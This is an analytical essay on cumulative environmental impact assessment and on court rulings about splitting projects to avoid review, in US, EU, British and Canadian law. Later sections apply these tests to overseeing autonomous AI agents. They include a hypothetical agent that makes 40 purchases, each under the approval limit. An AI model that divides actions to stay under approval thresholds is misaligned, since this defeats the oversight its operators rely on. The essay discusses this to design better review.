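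In *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026) examined litigation and appeals documents finalised between 2010 and 2020 involving the Bureau of Land Management, which manages large areas of federal land. They separately examined the Bureau's environmental analyses for decisions in Alaska and Colorado completed before 2020. These analyses often considered cumulative effects but rarely included elements the Bureau's policy recommended, such as citations, methods and a defined scope. The legal challenges mostly concerned analyses that were missing altogether. The researchers concluded that many of the historical problems persist.

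This result and the 1992 sample together suggest that agencies have learned to include the section without doing much of the analysis. But the two studies covered different agencies and addressed different questions, so comparing them can't establish a trend. The court documents are also biased, because they cover only disputes that someone thought worth taking to court.

All these audits compare documents with guidance, so they can't show what happened to the rivers and forests. Serious damage can follow a thorough assessment, because the agency can approve the project anyway, and a resource with plenty of capacity left may be unharmed even if the assessment was thin. The audits also miss harm that was prevented early, as when a planner foresees trouble and moves a road before anyone writes the assessment. To learn whether assessment protects anything, researchers would have to compare the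 later condition of similar places that had good and bad assessments. The audits do show that many agencies approved projects without information about the cumulative effect, which is a serious failure even where that effect turned out to be tolerable.

### Why the assessments fail

Cumulative impact assessment often fails partly because analysts usually measure a project's direct effects against conditions just before it starts, which include all the damage done so far. Suppose each new project in a marsh destroys 1% of what is left. Analysts will accurately report a 1% loss each time, even after 69 projects have destroyed half the marsh.

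Senner and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the present as the baseline for direct effects and adding a past reference point, ideally a year before development began. Analysts then describe what happened between the two dates. If the early records are missing, they can use a more recent year when the resource was in a sustainable condition. This helps with the marsh, but analysts have less information about earlier years. The Council on Environmental Quality noted that forest cover records may go back several decades and water quality records a much shorter time, so accounts of past damage are often only descriptive.

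Drawing a study's boundary too narrowly around the project can hide as much as a late baseline does. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published a report on coastal pollution. State officials told it about an impact statement for rerouting and widening a highway that had left out the growth the road would encourage, which would have exceeded the state's planning limits by 100%. Even if the statement assessed the road itself well, it missed the houses and shops that followed, which were the larger part of the effect.

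Widening the study area can make a project's damage look negligible. Suppose a project fills two hectares of a 40-hectare wetland, destroying 5% of it. If analysts instead consider the whole river basin, which has 20,000 hectares of wetland, the same loss is 0.01%. Both figures are correct, and a developer will prefer the second. Schultz found that the choice of scale was one of six recurring issues in lawsuits over the Forest Service's cumulative analyses between 1998 and 2009.

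The handbook's examples of cumulative loss include the wetlands that developers fill under the Army Corps of Engineers' national permit. Each filled patch is tiny compared with the nation's wetlands, but almost any increment looks negligible next to a large total. Senner and colleagues recommended putting a project's effect in perspective by estimating what percentage of the cumulative effect it causes. This is useful for dividing responsibility, but to judge whether the total is acceptable, analysts have to compare it with what the resource can withstand.

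Often nobody has decided how much total harm counts as significant. The Council considered such thresholds critical to the whole method but admitted that they were often hard to find. Where none existed, it told analysts to compare the total with national, regional or local goals, which agencies, developers and the public should work out together. An analyst with a deadline may find no such goals and then has to decide whether the total is significant largely on personal judgement.

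Air is a partial exception. Rutherford and colleagues found that the Bureau of Land Management consistently analysed cumulative effects on air in more detail than those on other resources. They did not establish why, but the analysis is probably easier because the Environmental Protection Agency already defines regions for air quality, which analysts can use as boundaries, and the law already limits several common pollutants.

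Even with a limit, calculating the sum requires data about what other people are doing, which some analysts can get much more easily than others. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses another dam on a river in Maine, it can look up the dams it has already licensed there. But the power plant's analyst has to learn about a private logging company's plans, and the Council warned that private plans are usually harder to identify than those of government bodies. This may be one reason why so many of the 1992 assessments counted only similar actions, since an agency has records of many of these in its own files.

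Agencies also have little reason to check their predictions. Monitoring is the last of the eleven steps, after the agency has made its decision and the staff have moved on to other projects. Some of the 1992 assessments made no prediction of their own. Five took conclusions from an earlier document, and one pointed to a future analysis. Relying on another document can be a sensible way to avoid repeating work if that document contains the analysis.

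The Trans-Alaska Pipeline is a useful contrast because its right-of-way expired. To renew it, the Bureau of Land Management had to prepare a new impact statement that considered the cumulative effects of the existing pipeline. An expiry date gives an agency an occasion to compare predictions with results and gives the pipeline's owners a reason to cooperate. Senner and colleagues hoped a standard format would make such comparisons possible across many projects.

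The last cause, and the hardest to remove by better analysis, is that an agency may know the total harm but have no power over it. On some rivers, a series of hydropower dams and reservoirs blocks fish. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses the dams, but the Army Corps of Engineers runs the reservoirs, so the Commission couldn't fix the whole problem even with a perfect study. In Canada, authorities had allocated more than 100% of the water in at least one of the country's major western river systems by 2010. A strict cap might have prevented that, but an assessment of one more withdrawal is only advice to whoever decides whether to allow it.

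### One project at a time, or the whole region?

Canadian critics argued in 2006 that most of these failures arise because cumulative assessment takes place inside the approval process for single projects. In their view, it had failed to protect the ecosystems it was meant to sustain. They complained that assessments aim at getting a project approved, that practitioners interpret cumulative effects weakly and treat them as separate from the project's own impacts, that hardly anyone understands the ecological thresholds, and that assessments handle future developments badly. They did not blame the science, because good guidance had existed since the 1970s and 1980s and practitioners had largely ignored it.

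Under Canada's 2012 assessment law, the company proposing a project had to take account of its effects in combination with other activities that "have been or will be carried out". A mining company can describe its own mine well, but it has no authority to demand a competitor's plans, no power to make anyone else cut back, and no interest in finding that the valley can't sustain another mine. The wording also leaves out development that is likely but not certain. A first mine may lead to a road, and the road may lead to five more mines that nobody has yet proposed. A regional study could compare futures with one, three and six mines and assess which of them the valley can sustain.

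The critics still wanted better project assessments, but they expected most of the benefit to come from regional assessments and frameworks, or perhaps from land-use planning. A regional body would set limits for the valley, and each project would have to stay within them.

Others think the existing procedure can be repaired. In 2002 Senner and colleagues wrote that the biggest obstacle in their experience was the lack of a straightforward method that people could apply cheaply, quickly and consistently. Later defenders described the practice as maturing and stressed collaboration, since no single developer or agency holds all the data. The US Geological Survey's *Developing a step-by-step process for assessing cumulative effects* describes the agency's current work with the Bureau of Land Management on a standard procedure, tested on common types of project and accompanied by worked examples.

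That project suggests that the lack of a method is only part of the explanation. The Council published eleven steps in 1997, and Senner and colleagues simplified them five years later. If agencies still need a step-by-step process, something other than a lack of steps has been stopping them. But Rutherford and colleagues found that many features of the analyses varied between offices of the same Bureau, under the same law. Offices with weaker analyses could presumably learn from those with better ones, which supports those who want more training and clearer guidance.

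The same study offers some support for the regional side. Analyses of single sites often rely on a broader analysis of a larger area, and these broader analyses more often contained the recommended methods, citations and scope. However, this finding only concerns what the documents contain, and larger studies probably have more money and time. Working at a higher level also doesn't guarantee quality. European law requires planners to consider cumulative effects when they assess the environmental consequences of spatial plans, but reports on Italian and English plans have treated those effects unsatisfactorily.

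Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking up, down, and sideways*, examined decisions about development and resources around the Bay of Fundy, on Canada's Atlantic coast, and found both weaknesses and opportunities for improvement. They support moving much of the cumulative work from project assessments to regional ones, but want people at every level of planning to consider cumulative effects and share their technical results with the other levels. Project analysts would then no longer have to reconstruct the whole bay's history for each proposal, and regional planners would learn what each project actually added.

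This seems the most convincing position, because each level holds information that the other lacks. It works only if project decisions must respect the regional result. If an agency can approve another project even after the regional study finds that the bay has reached its limit, that study has the same weakness as the old project study. American law has recently moved away from stricter scrutiny. Kranz and Perls (2025) expect that a Supreme Court decision that year and changes to the regulations may lead to reviews that miss some of a project's effects. They add that agencies that shorten their reviews too far may face more lawsuits and opposition, and take longer than before.

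## American court decisions on projects split into parts

A developer or an agency can sometimes avoid a full environmental impact statement by dividing a project, because the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires one only where the effects may be significant. The Act also covers private projects that need a federal permit. If a company seeks permission for a long pipeline in four pieces, the permitting agency can study each piece briefly, find none of them significant, and never write a full statement about the pipeline. (Agencies can also exempt whole categories of minor action in advance, which is a separate matter.)

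American judges have been developing tests for this kind of segmentation since the 1970s. Like anyone who oversees agents, they have to decide which of many separately approved actions should be assessed together.

### Five disputes over what belongs together

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), an environmental group wanted the Interior Department to prepare a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require one because the National Environmental Policy Act applies to proposals, and the department had studied the region but never proposed a plan for it. But the Court added that an agency must consider several proposals together if they would have a combined effect on a region and are pending before the agency at the same time. Later challengers have relied on that statement, though it doesn't cover proposals pending at different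 times or before different agencies.

*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a road that the Forest Service wanted to build in an Idaho forest. The Service studied the road alone, found no significant impact, and left the timber sales it would serve for later studies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the road and the sales were connected because loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and nobody would have built it otherwise. The Service argued that the sales were still too uncertain to study. The court disagreed, reasoning that the sales were certain enough to study with the road because the Service had already used the timber's value to justify the road's cost. According to Woolverton (2021), in *Turning a Blind Eye to the Environment*, a joint study could reveal that the road and the logging together would destroy grey wolf habitat and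 wash sediment into the Salmon River, harming its fish.

Courts sometimes allow an agency to study one part of a project on its own. Los Angeles had planned a subway line of about 18 miles, then dropped that plan in favour of a stretch of about four. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), opponents argued that the government should have studied the longer line. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because the short stretch had logical end points, would be useful even if nobody extended it, left other options open, and did not irretrievably commit federal money to the rest.

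The same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied these factors much more strictly in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). Tennessee Gas owned a pipeline from the gas fields of western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Between 2010 and 2013 it laid a wider pipe beside the old one along the whole eastern leg, in four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The Commission reviewed each project separately. Its study of the third project left out the other three, although the first was under construction and the company applied for the other two before the Commission decided on the third. The environmental groups that sued said the third project cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together permanently deforested 628 acres.

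The Commission argued that each project stood alone because each had its own contracts with gas shippers. This did not persuade the judges, because the Commission requires a pipeline company to have such contracts before it will approve any expansion. All the gas entered at one end of the leg, passed through every new section and left at the other end, so no customer took gas from the third project in particular. The company had also asked to combine the costs of the first and third projects when setting its prices, because the expensive first project had made the third one cheap. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms of daily capacity with 130 miles of pipe (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third added 636,000 with 40 miles.

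The Commission also defended its dividing lines by saying that no other end point would have been more logical. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, the Commission could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.

Tennessee Gas said that when it began the first project, it had not known it would end up replacing the whole line. The judges accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because by the time of the third review the Commission could see how the projects were connected. A series of actions can therefore count as segmented even if nobody set out to evade review. The judges also gave great weight to timing. If the first project had been in service for a decade before the third came up, they wrote, the gap would have supported treating the two as independent.

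The Commission won a similar case four years later, *City of Boston Delegation v. FERC* (2018). Opponents of a gas pipeline expansion in New England argued that the Commission should have reviewed it together with two later expansions of the same system. The Commission had approved the first expansion in March 2015, and the company did not apply for the second until that October. The D.C. Circuit upheld the separate review because the Commission was not considering the projects at the same time and because each served its own customers and could operate without the others.

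### Five questions to ask

These rulings suggest five questions for someone who has to decide whether to review several actions together.

- Independent utility: would this action be worth taking if the others never happened?
- Logical end points: is there a reason to start and stop here, apart from keeping the part small?
- Interdependence: does one action trigger another, require it, or rely on it for its justification?
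- Overlap in time: are the actions under way or awaiting approval during the same period?
- Foreclosure of alternatives: would approving this action make it hard to refuse or change the next one?

Courts have no formula for weighing the answers, and reasonable people disagree about them. Rigney (2015) argues in *Clogging the Pipeline* that the Tennessee Gas projects met the *Taxpayers Watchdog* criteria for separate review and that their timing showed they were separate. The company's own pricing request is hard to reconcile with that view.

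Roads are more difficult, because every stretch of road makes the connecting stretches more useful. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit let officials in Maryland widen 16 miles of an interstate highway without studying the roads it joined. The judges reasoned that if mutual benefit were enough to require joint review, no road project could be reviewed alone. They also saw little point in looking for a natural end to a road within a city's network, where 45% of the drivers neither started nor finished at the obvious junction. When the Commission cited this case in 2014, the court replied that the pipeline was different because it had no branches.

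### Counting projects that really are separate

An agency has two separate duties, and it can meet either while failing the other. It must review connected actions together in a single study, and it must count the effects of unrelated projects on the same place, even when it studies one project alone. Woolverton distinguishes the duties by who acts. The joint study covers the agency's own other proposals, while the cumulative total includes effects from any reasonably foreseeable action by anyone. For example, an agency does not have to write a joint impact statement for a federal timber sale and a private mine, but it must count the mine's silt when it assesses the sale's cumulative effects.

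The D.C. Circuit had earlier said that an assessment of cumulative effects must identify the area affected, the project's effects there, other actions and their effects, and the overall effect. These requirements resemble the steps in the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook. In the Tennessee Gas case, the Commission also failed to meet these requirements. It stated that the other projects were not expected to contribute significantly, then analysed only the third. It excluded one of the others for being at least 25 miles away.

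Two of the three judges thought this was the better ground for the decision. Judge Brown would have ruled on it alone, partly because several of the projects were finished by then and the only practical remedy was a more thorough count. Another advantage of counting is that people can add up the damage from four projects without first agreeing on whether they are one project.

The Ninth Circuit relied on the same duty in a 2025 case about the Twisp project, a plan to thin and burn a forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. According to Perkins Coie's *Cumulative Impacts Analysis of Forest Thinning Project Inadequate Under NEPA*, a wildfire burned part of the project area after the draft study but before the final one. The Forest Service then cut the project by 69% and created a separate project, Midnight, for the burned land. The judges didn't require a new round of public comment on the smaller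 project, because it would do less harm than the original. But they ruled that, although the Service had an innocent reason to divide the work, it broke the law by leaving Midnight out of its cumulative analysis when it had enough information to include it.

### The Supreme Court narrows the count

A few weeks after the Twisp ruling, the Supreme Court weakened the duty to count in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Board's impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long, but it did not examine in detail the extra drilling the line would encourage in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside. It reasoned that the railway's undisputed purpose was to increase oil production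 and that the Board had the power to refuse permission.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, all eight justices who took part voted to reverse (SCOTUSblog). The majority held that an agency must study the effects of "the project at hand" but not those of separate projects, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference about what a study covers (opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis, *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), an agency may now draw a "manageable line" that leaves out projects separate in time or place, even if they are foreseeable and would never happen without the one under review. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They reasoned that the railway would have to carry whatever freight customers brought, so the Board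 could not have rejected it because of the oil, and studying the oil would not have changed its decision.

Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) notes that the majority distinguished a project's own distant effects, such as erosion that flows for miles and harms fish, from effects that arise through somebody else's separate project. An agency can be required to trace the first kind over long distances, but it can usually stop at the point where another party makes a decision. This is almost the reverse of the old definition of a cumulative impact, which covered other actions no matter who took them.

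Scholars disagree about how much the ruling changes. The Congressional Research Service calls it a potential departure from the traditional treatment of cumulative impacts. Kranz and Perls worry that it blurs the line between separate projects and unlawful segmentation, because courts will now defer to agencies on the factual question of whether two projects are separate. The majority assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining in their own reviews, but Kranz and Perls point out that it offered no evidence for this and that many of those projects may become exempt from review.

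Paterson's *After Cumulative Effects* (2026) predicts that agencies will split projects by jurisdiction instead of by mile, with each agency studying only the activities it regulates. A rail agency could then write a complete study of the railway and another agency a complete study of the wells, and no one would be responsible for the combined effects. The danger is real, but *Seven County* did not decide whether every kind of split is allowed. The drilling and refining in that case were other companies' future projects, outside the Board's authority. In the Tennessee Gas case, one company had brought four pieces of one pipeline to one agency within about two years. A court could follow *Seven County* and still require a joint study of those four pieces.

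### What remains of the federal rules

The rules that agencies had to follow also changed four times in five years. The Council on Environmental Quality had required agencies to consider cumulative effects since 1978. It removed the requirement in 2020, restored it in 2022 and kept it in a 2024 revision. It then withdrew all its NEPA rules, effective April 2025, after President Trump revoked the order that gave it authority to issue them. Paterson quotes the accompanying memorandum, which tells agencies to analyse reasonably foreseeable effects and notes that the Act never uses the term "cumulative effects".

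The 2020 rules dropped the requirement to count cumulative effects but still required agencies to study connected actions together. Woolverton writes that under those rules nobody would have considered how the road and the timber sales in *Thomas v. Peterson* affected the wolves and the river. That seems too strong, because the road and the sales depended on each other and so were connected actions. The rules would have weakened review more in a case with unconnected projects, such as a private mine beside a federal logging site.

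The Council's rules are gone, but the Act still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of whatever they propose. The Supreme Court did not overrule *Kleppe*. Some agencies also have their own rules against splitting projects. For example, when Kranz and Perls wrote in June 2025, federal highway rules still required a project to have logical end points and independent utility and not to restrict the alternatives. Agencies can also choose to consider more effects than they must.

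Courts still apply the old rules to decisions that agencies made while those rules were in force. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Mulholland*, decided in March 2026, Kathleen DeSoto, a federal magistrate judge in Montana, applied the 2022 version of the rules to the Round Star project in the Flathead National Forest, which includes timber sales. The Forest Service had left a neighbouring project, Cyclone Bill, out of its Round Star study. Cyclone Bill covers 12,300 acres, according to the Daily Inter Lake (2026), and the Service had announced it in March 2023, more than a year before finishing the study.

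The Service argued that Cyclone Bill had not been foreseeable because nobody had approved it yet, that the later study of Cyclone Bill covered both projects, and that *Seven County* entitled it to deference. DeSoto rejected all three arguments. Officials had often discussed the two projects in the same meetings, and deference could not override the plain words of a rule requiring the Service to count foreseeable actions. But she let the Service leave a third project, Stovepipe, out of its analysis of grizzly bears, because earlier studies had found its effects on them minor. She called the line the Service had drawn there "faint" but manageable. She blocked Round Star until the Service corrected its study. Justia's *Alliance for the Wild Rockies, et al. v. Mulholland, et al* (2026) lists an appeal filed that June.

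A smaller dispute in the same case concerned the forest plan's limit on timber projects, which may clear and regrow no more than 15% of the lynx habitat in one area over ten years. Round Star would bring the figure to 13.6%, not counting Cyclone Bill. The Service interpreted the limit as covering only work already done or approved, and DeSoto deferred to it. This works if officials decide on projects one after another, because the second decision then has to count the first project. If two offices approved projects on the same day, each project could be within the limit on its own, but the two together might exceed it. This would happen far more often with agents than with foresters, because agents submit requests so close together.

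### What the case counts can show

*2025 NEPA Case Law Update* (Danko, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted 32 federal appeals decisions that reviewed environmental studies in 2025. Four involved claims of segmentation or connected actions, and the agencies won all four. Overall, agencies won 56% of the decisions before *Seven County* and 92% of those after it.

The ruling probably explains part of that rise, since judges cited it repeatedly, but the mix of cases also changed. The Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, accounted for six of the 16 earlier decisions and lost four of them, but had only one case in the later group. Agencies had already won seven of the other ten earlier decisions. Four segmentation claims are too few to show that courts have abandoned the doctrine.

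Published rulings are a selected sample, since few of the agencies' many short studies reach an appeals court. Challengers generally have to show that the decision would harm them and that they raised their objections while the agency was still considering the project. They also need money for lawyers. The sample is geographically lopsided too, since the Ninth Circuit issued 231 of the 471 appeals decisions that Danko and colleagues counted for 2006 to 2025. These figures don't measure how often agencies split projects or how much harm follows. The rulings are better evidence of how judges reason when a well-organised opponent challenges a split.

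Opponents can challenge the splitting of a project only if they can see its parts. The groups that challenged Tennessee Gas could read its applications, and they complained about the splitting in November 2010, four months before the company formally applied for the third project. People affected by autonomous agents rarely have a similar public record of what the agents are doing.

### Does joint review cause delay?

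Rigney's main practical objection to the Tennessee Gas ruling is that it would expand reviews and slow pipelines the country needed. The Supreme Court made a similar complaint in the Utah railway case. The Board had approved the railway in December 2021 after a 3,600-page review, but construction had not begun when the Court ruled in May 2025.

The railway case is weak evidence against joint review, because the dispute was about counting other companies' drilling and refining. In the pipeline case, the Commission could have studied the four projects together while it had the third under review, and the court did not ask it to wait for projects that nobody had proposed. The lawsuits that Kranz and Perls expect from shortened reviews also take time. At Round Star, the Service now has to redo work that it could have done in 2024. These are single cases, though, and measuring how much time joint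 review adds would require comparing how long similar projects took with and without it.

For agents, most of the delay would come from people. A program can add up a thousand logged actions almost instantly, but a manager who has to approve the total may take until the next morning. This delay is an argument for grouping actions only where there is some reason to think they belong together.

### Applying the tests to agents

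Of the courts' tests, interdependence applies best to autonomous agents. If an agent runs a file it wrote days earlier, it could not have taken the second step without the first, and a log can record that connection. The reasoning in *Thomas v. Peterson* is also useful. An agent might request access to a customer database because it plans to send those customers a mailing next week. If the mailing is definite enough to justify the access, a reviewer can reasonably insist on examining the mailing now.

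A reviewer can apply the independent utility test to an agent's actions by checking whether they serve a shared purpose. An agent refurbishing an office might make 40 purchases, each below the amount that needs approval. Few of them would make sense without the others, so the reviewer should look at the cost of the whole refurbishment. It doesn't matter whether the agent divided the spending to stay under the limit, just as it didn't matter what Tennessee Gas had planned in 2010.

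The concern that early steps can rule out alternatives also applies well to agents. An agent might copy a team's records to a new storage service, update the links and then cancel the old service. Each of the first two steps can be easy to reverse on its own, but together they can leave the team with little real choice about whether to cancel.

Logical end points are harder to find. An operator can reset every count by ending a session and starting a new one, much as the Commission could have divided its pipeline into ever shorter segments for approval. The end of a user's task is usually a better boundary than the end of a session, although some tasks never end. Overlap in time is even less useful to a reviewer, because thousands of unrelated agent actions can occur in the same minute and two closely related ones can be a week apart. The judges in the pipeline case were considering periods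 of years, and nobody has worked out the equivalent period for software.

None of the five tests links the actions of agents that belong to unrelated operators. In the invented clinic example, a reviewer could group one user's four spare bookings because they serve the same plans, but that group wastes one clinician hour a day, which is still trivial. Nothing connects it to the other 2,999 users' bookings. Each user's bookings are useful whatever other users do, do not depend on other users' bookings, begin and end with that user's own plans, and leave everyone else's choices open. The bookings overlap in time, but judges have treated overlap only as support for other connections.

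The duty to count effects regardless of who causes them would cover those bookings, but American law has just weakened it. *Kleppe* offers a more modest starting point, since it requires joint consideration of proposals pending before the same body at the same time. The clinic, rather than any operator, is in the position of that body, because all 12,000 requests arrive in its booking system.

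## European, British and Canadian rulings on thresholds and accumulated damage

American courts mostly ask whether several proposals are one project. Courts in Europe and Canada have also ruled on two questions that matter more when many unrelated people act. European judges have decided when a size threshold for review is unlawful because it exempts too much. A Canadian judge has held a government responsible for the total effect of many permits, without having to find fault with any single permit.

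### Size limits that let too much through

A 1985 EU directive, which member countries had to write into their own law, required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects. Some kinds of project always needed one. Each country could decide which others to assess, and could use size thresholds to do so. Ireland set thresholds of 50 hectares for cutting peat from bogs and 70 hectares for planting new forest. The 70 hectares included anything the same applicant had planted on adjacent land in the previous three years.

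In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found that Ireland was wrong to set its thresholds by size alone, because planting trees on a living bog destroys the bog even over a small area. The court also objected to the combined effects of the projects that the thresholds exempted. It ruled that a country may not set a threshold that in practice exempts every project of a certain kind, unless all the exempted projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects.

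Ireland did not deny that its authorities had never assessed a peat project, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry. Different developers could plant forests side by side without assessment if each stayed within 70 hectares. In the Burren, an expanse of limestone pavement in County Clare, a survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares in total. The sites averaged just over 4 hectares, and the threshold for assessment was 100. Ireland argued that 256 hectares was insignificant in a region of about 30,000. The judges looked instead at what the bulldozers had removed, including archaeological remains, and concluded that the clearances together were likely to have significant effects.

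Ireland also complained that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The judges replied that it didn't have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish rules. The directive is meant to prevent damage, so the Commission could act before any occurred.

An operator could test a tier of agent actions in the same way before any agent uses it, by asking whether the total would still be harmless if agents took every action the rule allows, in the numbers the operator expects. At the invented clinic, a rule that lets agents make any booking they can later cancel fails this test once the operator expects 12,000 spare bookings a day. The operator can run the test without waiting for a complaint, but needs an estimate of volume.

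Ireland's best argument was that many rural families cut turf for their own fires, and assessing a tiny plot would cost more than the turf was worth. Operators face the same difficulty when they ask people to approve every trivial action. The judges did not demand an assessment of every plot, and said Ireland could have set several thresholds, depending on the nature and location of the project. An operator could likewise set a lower limit on spare bookings at a clinic that is nearly full than at one with empty rooms.

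The Commission lost the part of the case about intensive sheep farming, which it said was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The judges accepted that sheep numbers had grown without restraint, but the Commission had not shown that grazing was a "project", so the directive did not apply. A duty to add up effects covers only what counts as an action under the rules. Similarly, an operator that logs bookings but not requests for available times would miss any harm the requests do to the clinic's website.

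### A power line across a border

A threshold can also fail because each authority measures only its own part of a project. An Italian company planned a power line with about 41 kilometres in Italy and 7.4 kilometres in Austria. The directive required an assessment for high-voltage lines longer than 15 kilometres. The government of the Austrian province of Carinthia decided that no assessment was needed because the Austrian section was too short.

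In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the CJEU ruled that the whole length of a cross-border power line counted towards the threshold for an environmental assessment. Otherwise a company could run a line through four countries, with 14 kilometres in each, and never face an assessment. Austria had to assess the project on its own territory, but not the Italian section, even though the Austrian part alone was below the threshold.

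This division of work would suit agents. The total across all operators would determine whether anyone has to investigate, and each operator would then examine its own share. But the Austrian authorities could ask one company for the power line's full length, because it was building both sections, whereas an operator whose agents make 40 of 12,000 bookings at a clinic has nobody to ask about the rest.

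### What happened after the rulings

The CJEU has continued to reject thresholds that depend on size alone. Agence Europe's *Austrian environmental assessment threshold is set too high* (2013) describes an Austrian rule that required assessments of airport changes only if they would add at least 20,000 flights a year, so an airport could have added 50 a day without one. According to WLR Daily's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013), the directive has direct effect in such a case, so people can rely on it in a national court despite the national threshold. The court applied the same reasoning to urban development in May 2023, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice rules on criteria that determine requirement to assess*.

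The dispute over peat continued after the European Commission won the Irish case. Ireland lowered its thresholds for peat and forestry in 2001, according to a summary by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Commission later referred Ireland to the court again for failing to assess peat extraction properly. In *European Commission v Ireland* (2026), an Advocate General gave the judges a non-binding opinion on another case, about peat cutting in protected sites. The Commission alleges that Ireland did too little to stop the cutting and should have restored the damaged sites.

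Ireland's experience suggests that a better threshold achieves little unless someone keeps measuring. At Clonfinane Bog, one of the Commission's examples from the 1990s, peat cutting began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. It already covered more than 50 hectares when someone first asked about an assessment in 1996.

### Who decides what the project is?

The CJEU has also ruled that developers and authorities may not avoid assessment by splitting projects. This is the European counterpart of the American rules on segmentation. *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) concerned the refurbishment of nearly all of Madrid's ring road, the M-30. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of road. The city treated the scheme as 15 separate projects, only one of which exceeded that length. By some estimates, the whole scheme would increase traffic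 by nearly 25%.

The city said that it had never meant to evade the directive and that the work would reduce congestion and accidents. The judges considered the expected benefits irrelevant to whether an assessment was necessary. They told the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 projects should be treated together, considering in particular how near and similar they were to one another and how they interacted.

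Closeness and similarity are easier to show than the interdependence that American judges look for. These two tests would link the clinic's 12,000 bookings, which are nearly identical and all affect one institution. However, the 15 road projects came from one city's plan, so the ruling is weak support for grouping the actions of strangers. The Irish case is stronger support because the judges explicitly considered different developers.

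Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* noted that the Madrid road was almost complete by the time of the ruling. Carnero González (2008), a member of the European Parliament, reported in a written question that the Madrid court had then ordered the city to scrap several of the underground sections. That remedy is hard to carry out once the tunnels exist. Agents can finish a task much faster than a city can dig a tunnel, so rulings on their actions could also come too late to undo the work easily.

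English judges have produced a more detailed list of factors. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), the High Court considered whether two housing developments were one project and found that they were separate. It asked whether the same person owned or promoted both sites, whether the council decided the applications together, whether either development could function without the other, and whether each was justified on its own and would go ahead alone. Common ownership is the easiest of these factors to check for agents, since an operator knows which agents it runs. Like the American tests, however, it does not link the actions of agents run by unrelated operators.

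*Ashchurch Rural Parish Council v Tewkesbury Borough Council* (2023) concerned a bridge over a railway, meant to open up land for housing. Council officers advised the planning committee that it could count the future housing's benefits but should leave out its harms. The Court of Appeal overturned the permission. It also held that the council should have asked whether the bridge was part of a larger project, even though the housing details were still uncertain. The Forest Service had been similarly inconsistent about its timber road in Idaho. Someone reviewing agents can insist on counting a later step's harms along with its benefits, as with the customer mailing, without deciding whether the steps form one project.

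Sometimes the reviewer defines a project too narrowly. In *MiningWatch Canada v. Canada (Fisheries and Oceans)* (2010), federal officials reviewing a proposed copper and gold mine in British Columbia left the mine and the mill out of their definition of the project. They assessed only related facilities, such as the storage of mining waste, which allowed them to use a less demanding procedure. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that officials could widen the project beyond what the developer had proposed but could not narrow it. It declared the review unlawful but let the approval stand.

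For agents, the task the user described is the equivalent of the developer's proposal. A reviewer who examines only one command from that task does what the Canadian officials did. Starting from the whole task would help the reviewer catch harmful combinations of steps, though an agent often chooses steps that the user never described.

### *Yahey*: a right worn away by many permits

The preceding cases all concern whether someone must carry out a review, but in *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021) the Supreme Court of British Columbia had to decide whether accumulated damage was itself unlawful. In *Yahey v British Columbia and the Clarification of the Standard*, Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) call the decision the first to hold that the cumulative effects of multiple projects can infringe a treaty.

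The Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in northeastern British Columbia, are a party to Treaty 8, which their ancestors joined in 1900. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, fish and trap, except on land that the government has "taken up" for purposes such as mining, lumbering or settlement. The Crown's negotiators also promised that people would be as free to hunt and fish afterwards as if they had never signed.

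Justice Emily Burke rejected the province's argument that it had broken the treaty only if it had taken up so much land that no meaningful right remained. That test, she said, would make a First Nation wait until its rights were almost gone before it could sue. She asked instead whether development had significantly or meaningfully diminished Blueberry members' ability to exercise their rights as part of their way of life. The province's lawyers pointed out that members still hunted and fished, but she reasoned that this did not prove nothing was wrong if people had to drive further to find a moose.

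Burke also had to choose the area in which to measure the loss. In an earlier case about a road, Alberta had compared the 23 square kilometres the road would occupy with the roughly 840,000 covered by Treaty 8. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to judge the effect on that scale, because hunters can't reasonably move to another nation's territory. Burke therefore measured the loss within Blueberry's own claim area of about 38,000 square kilometres.

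### Measuring the disturbance

Blueberry's main evidence was an atlas compiled almost entirely from the province's data. In 2016, industrial features such as roads, pipelines and logged areas occupied 13% of the claim area. Many of these features are long and narrow, and their effects on animals and hunters extend beyond their edges. When land within 250 metres of a feature was included, the disturbed share rose to 73%, and within 500 metres it was 84%. In a later dataset, which the province developed with several First Nations, the same two shares were 85% and 91% for 2018. Part of that increase may reflect new development, but the later dataset also included trails, recreation sites and communities.

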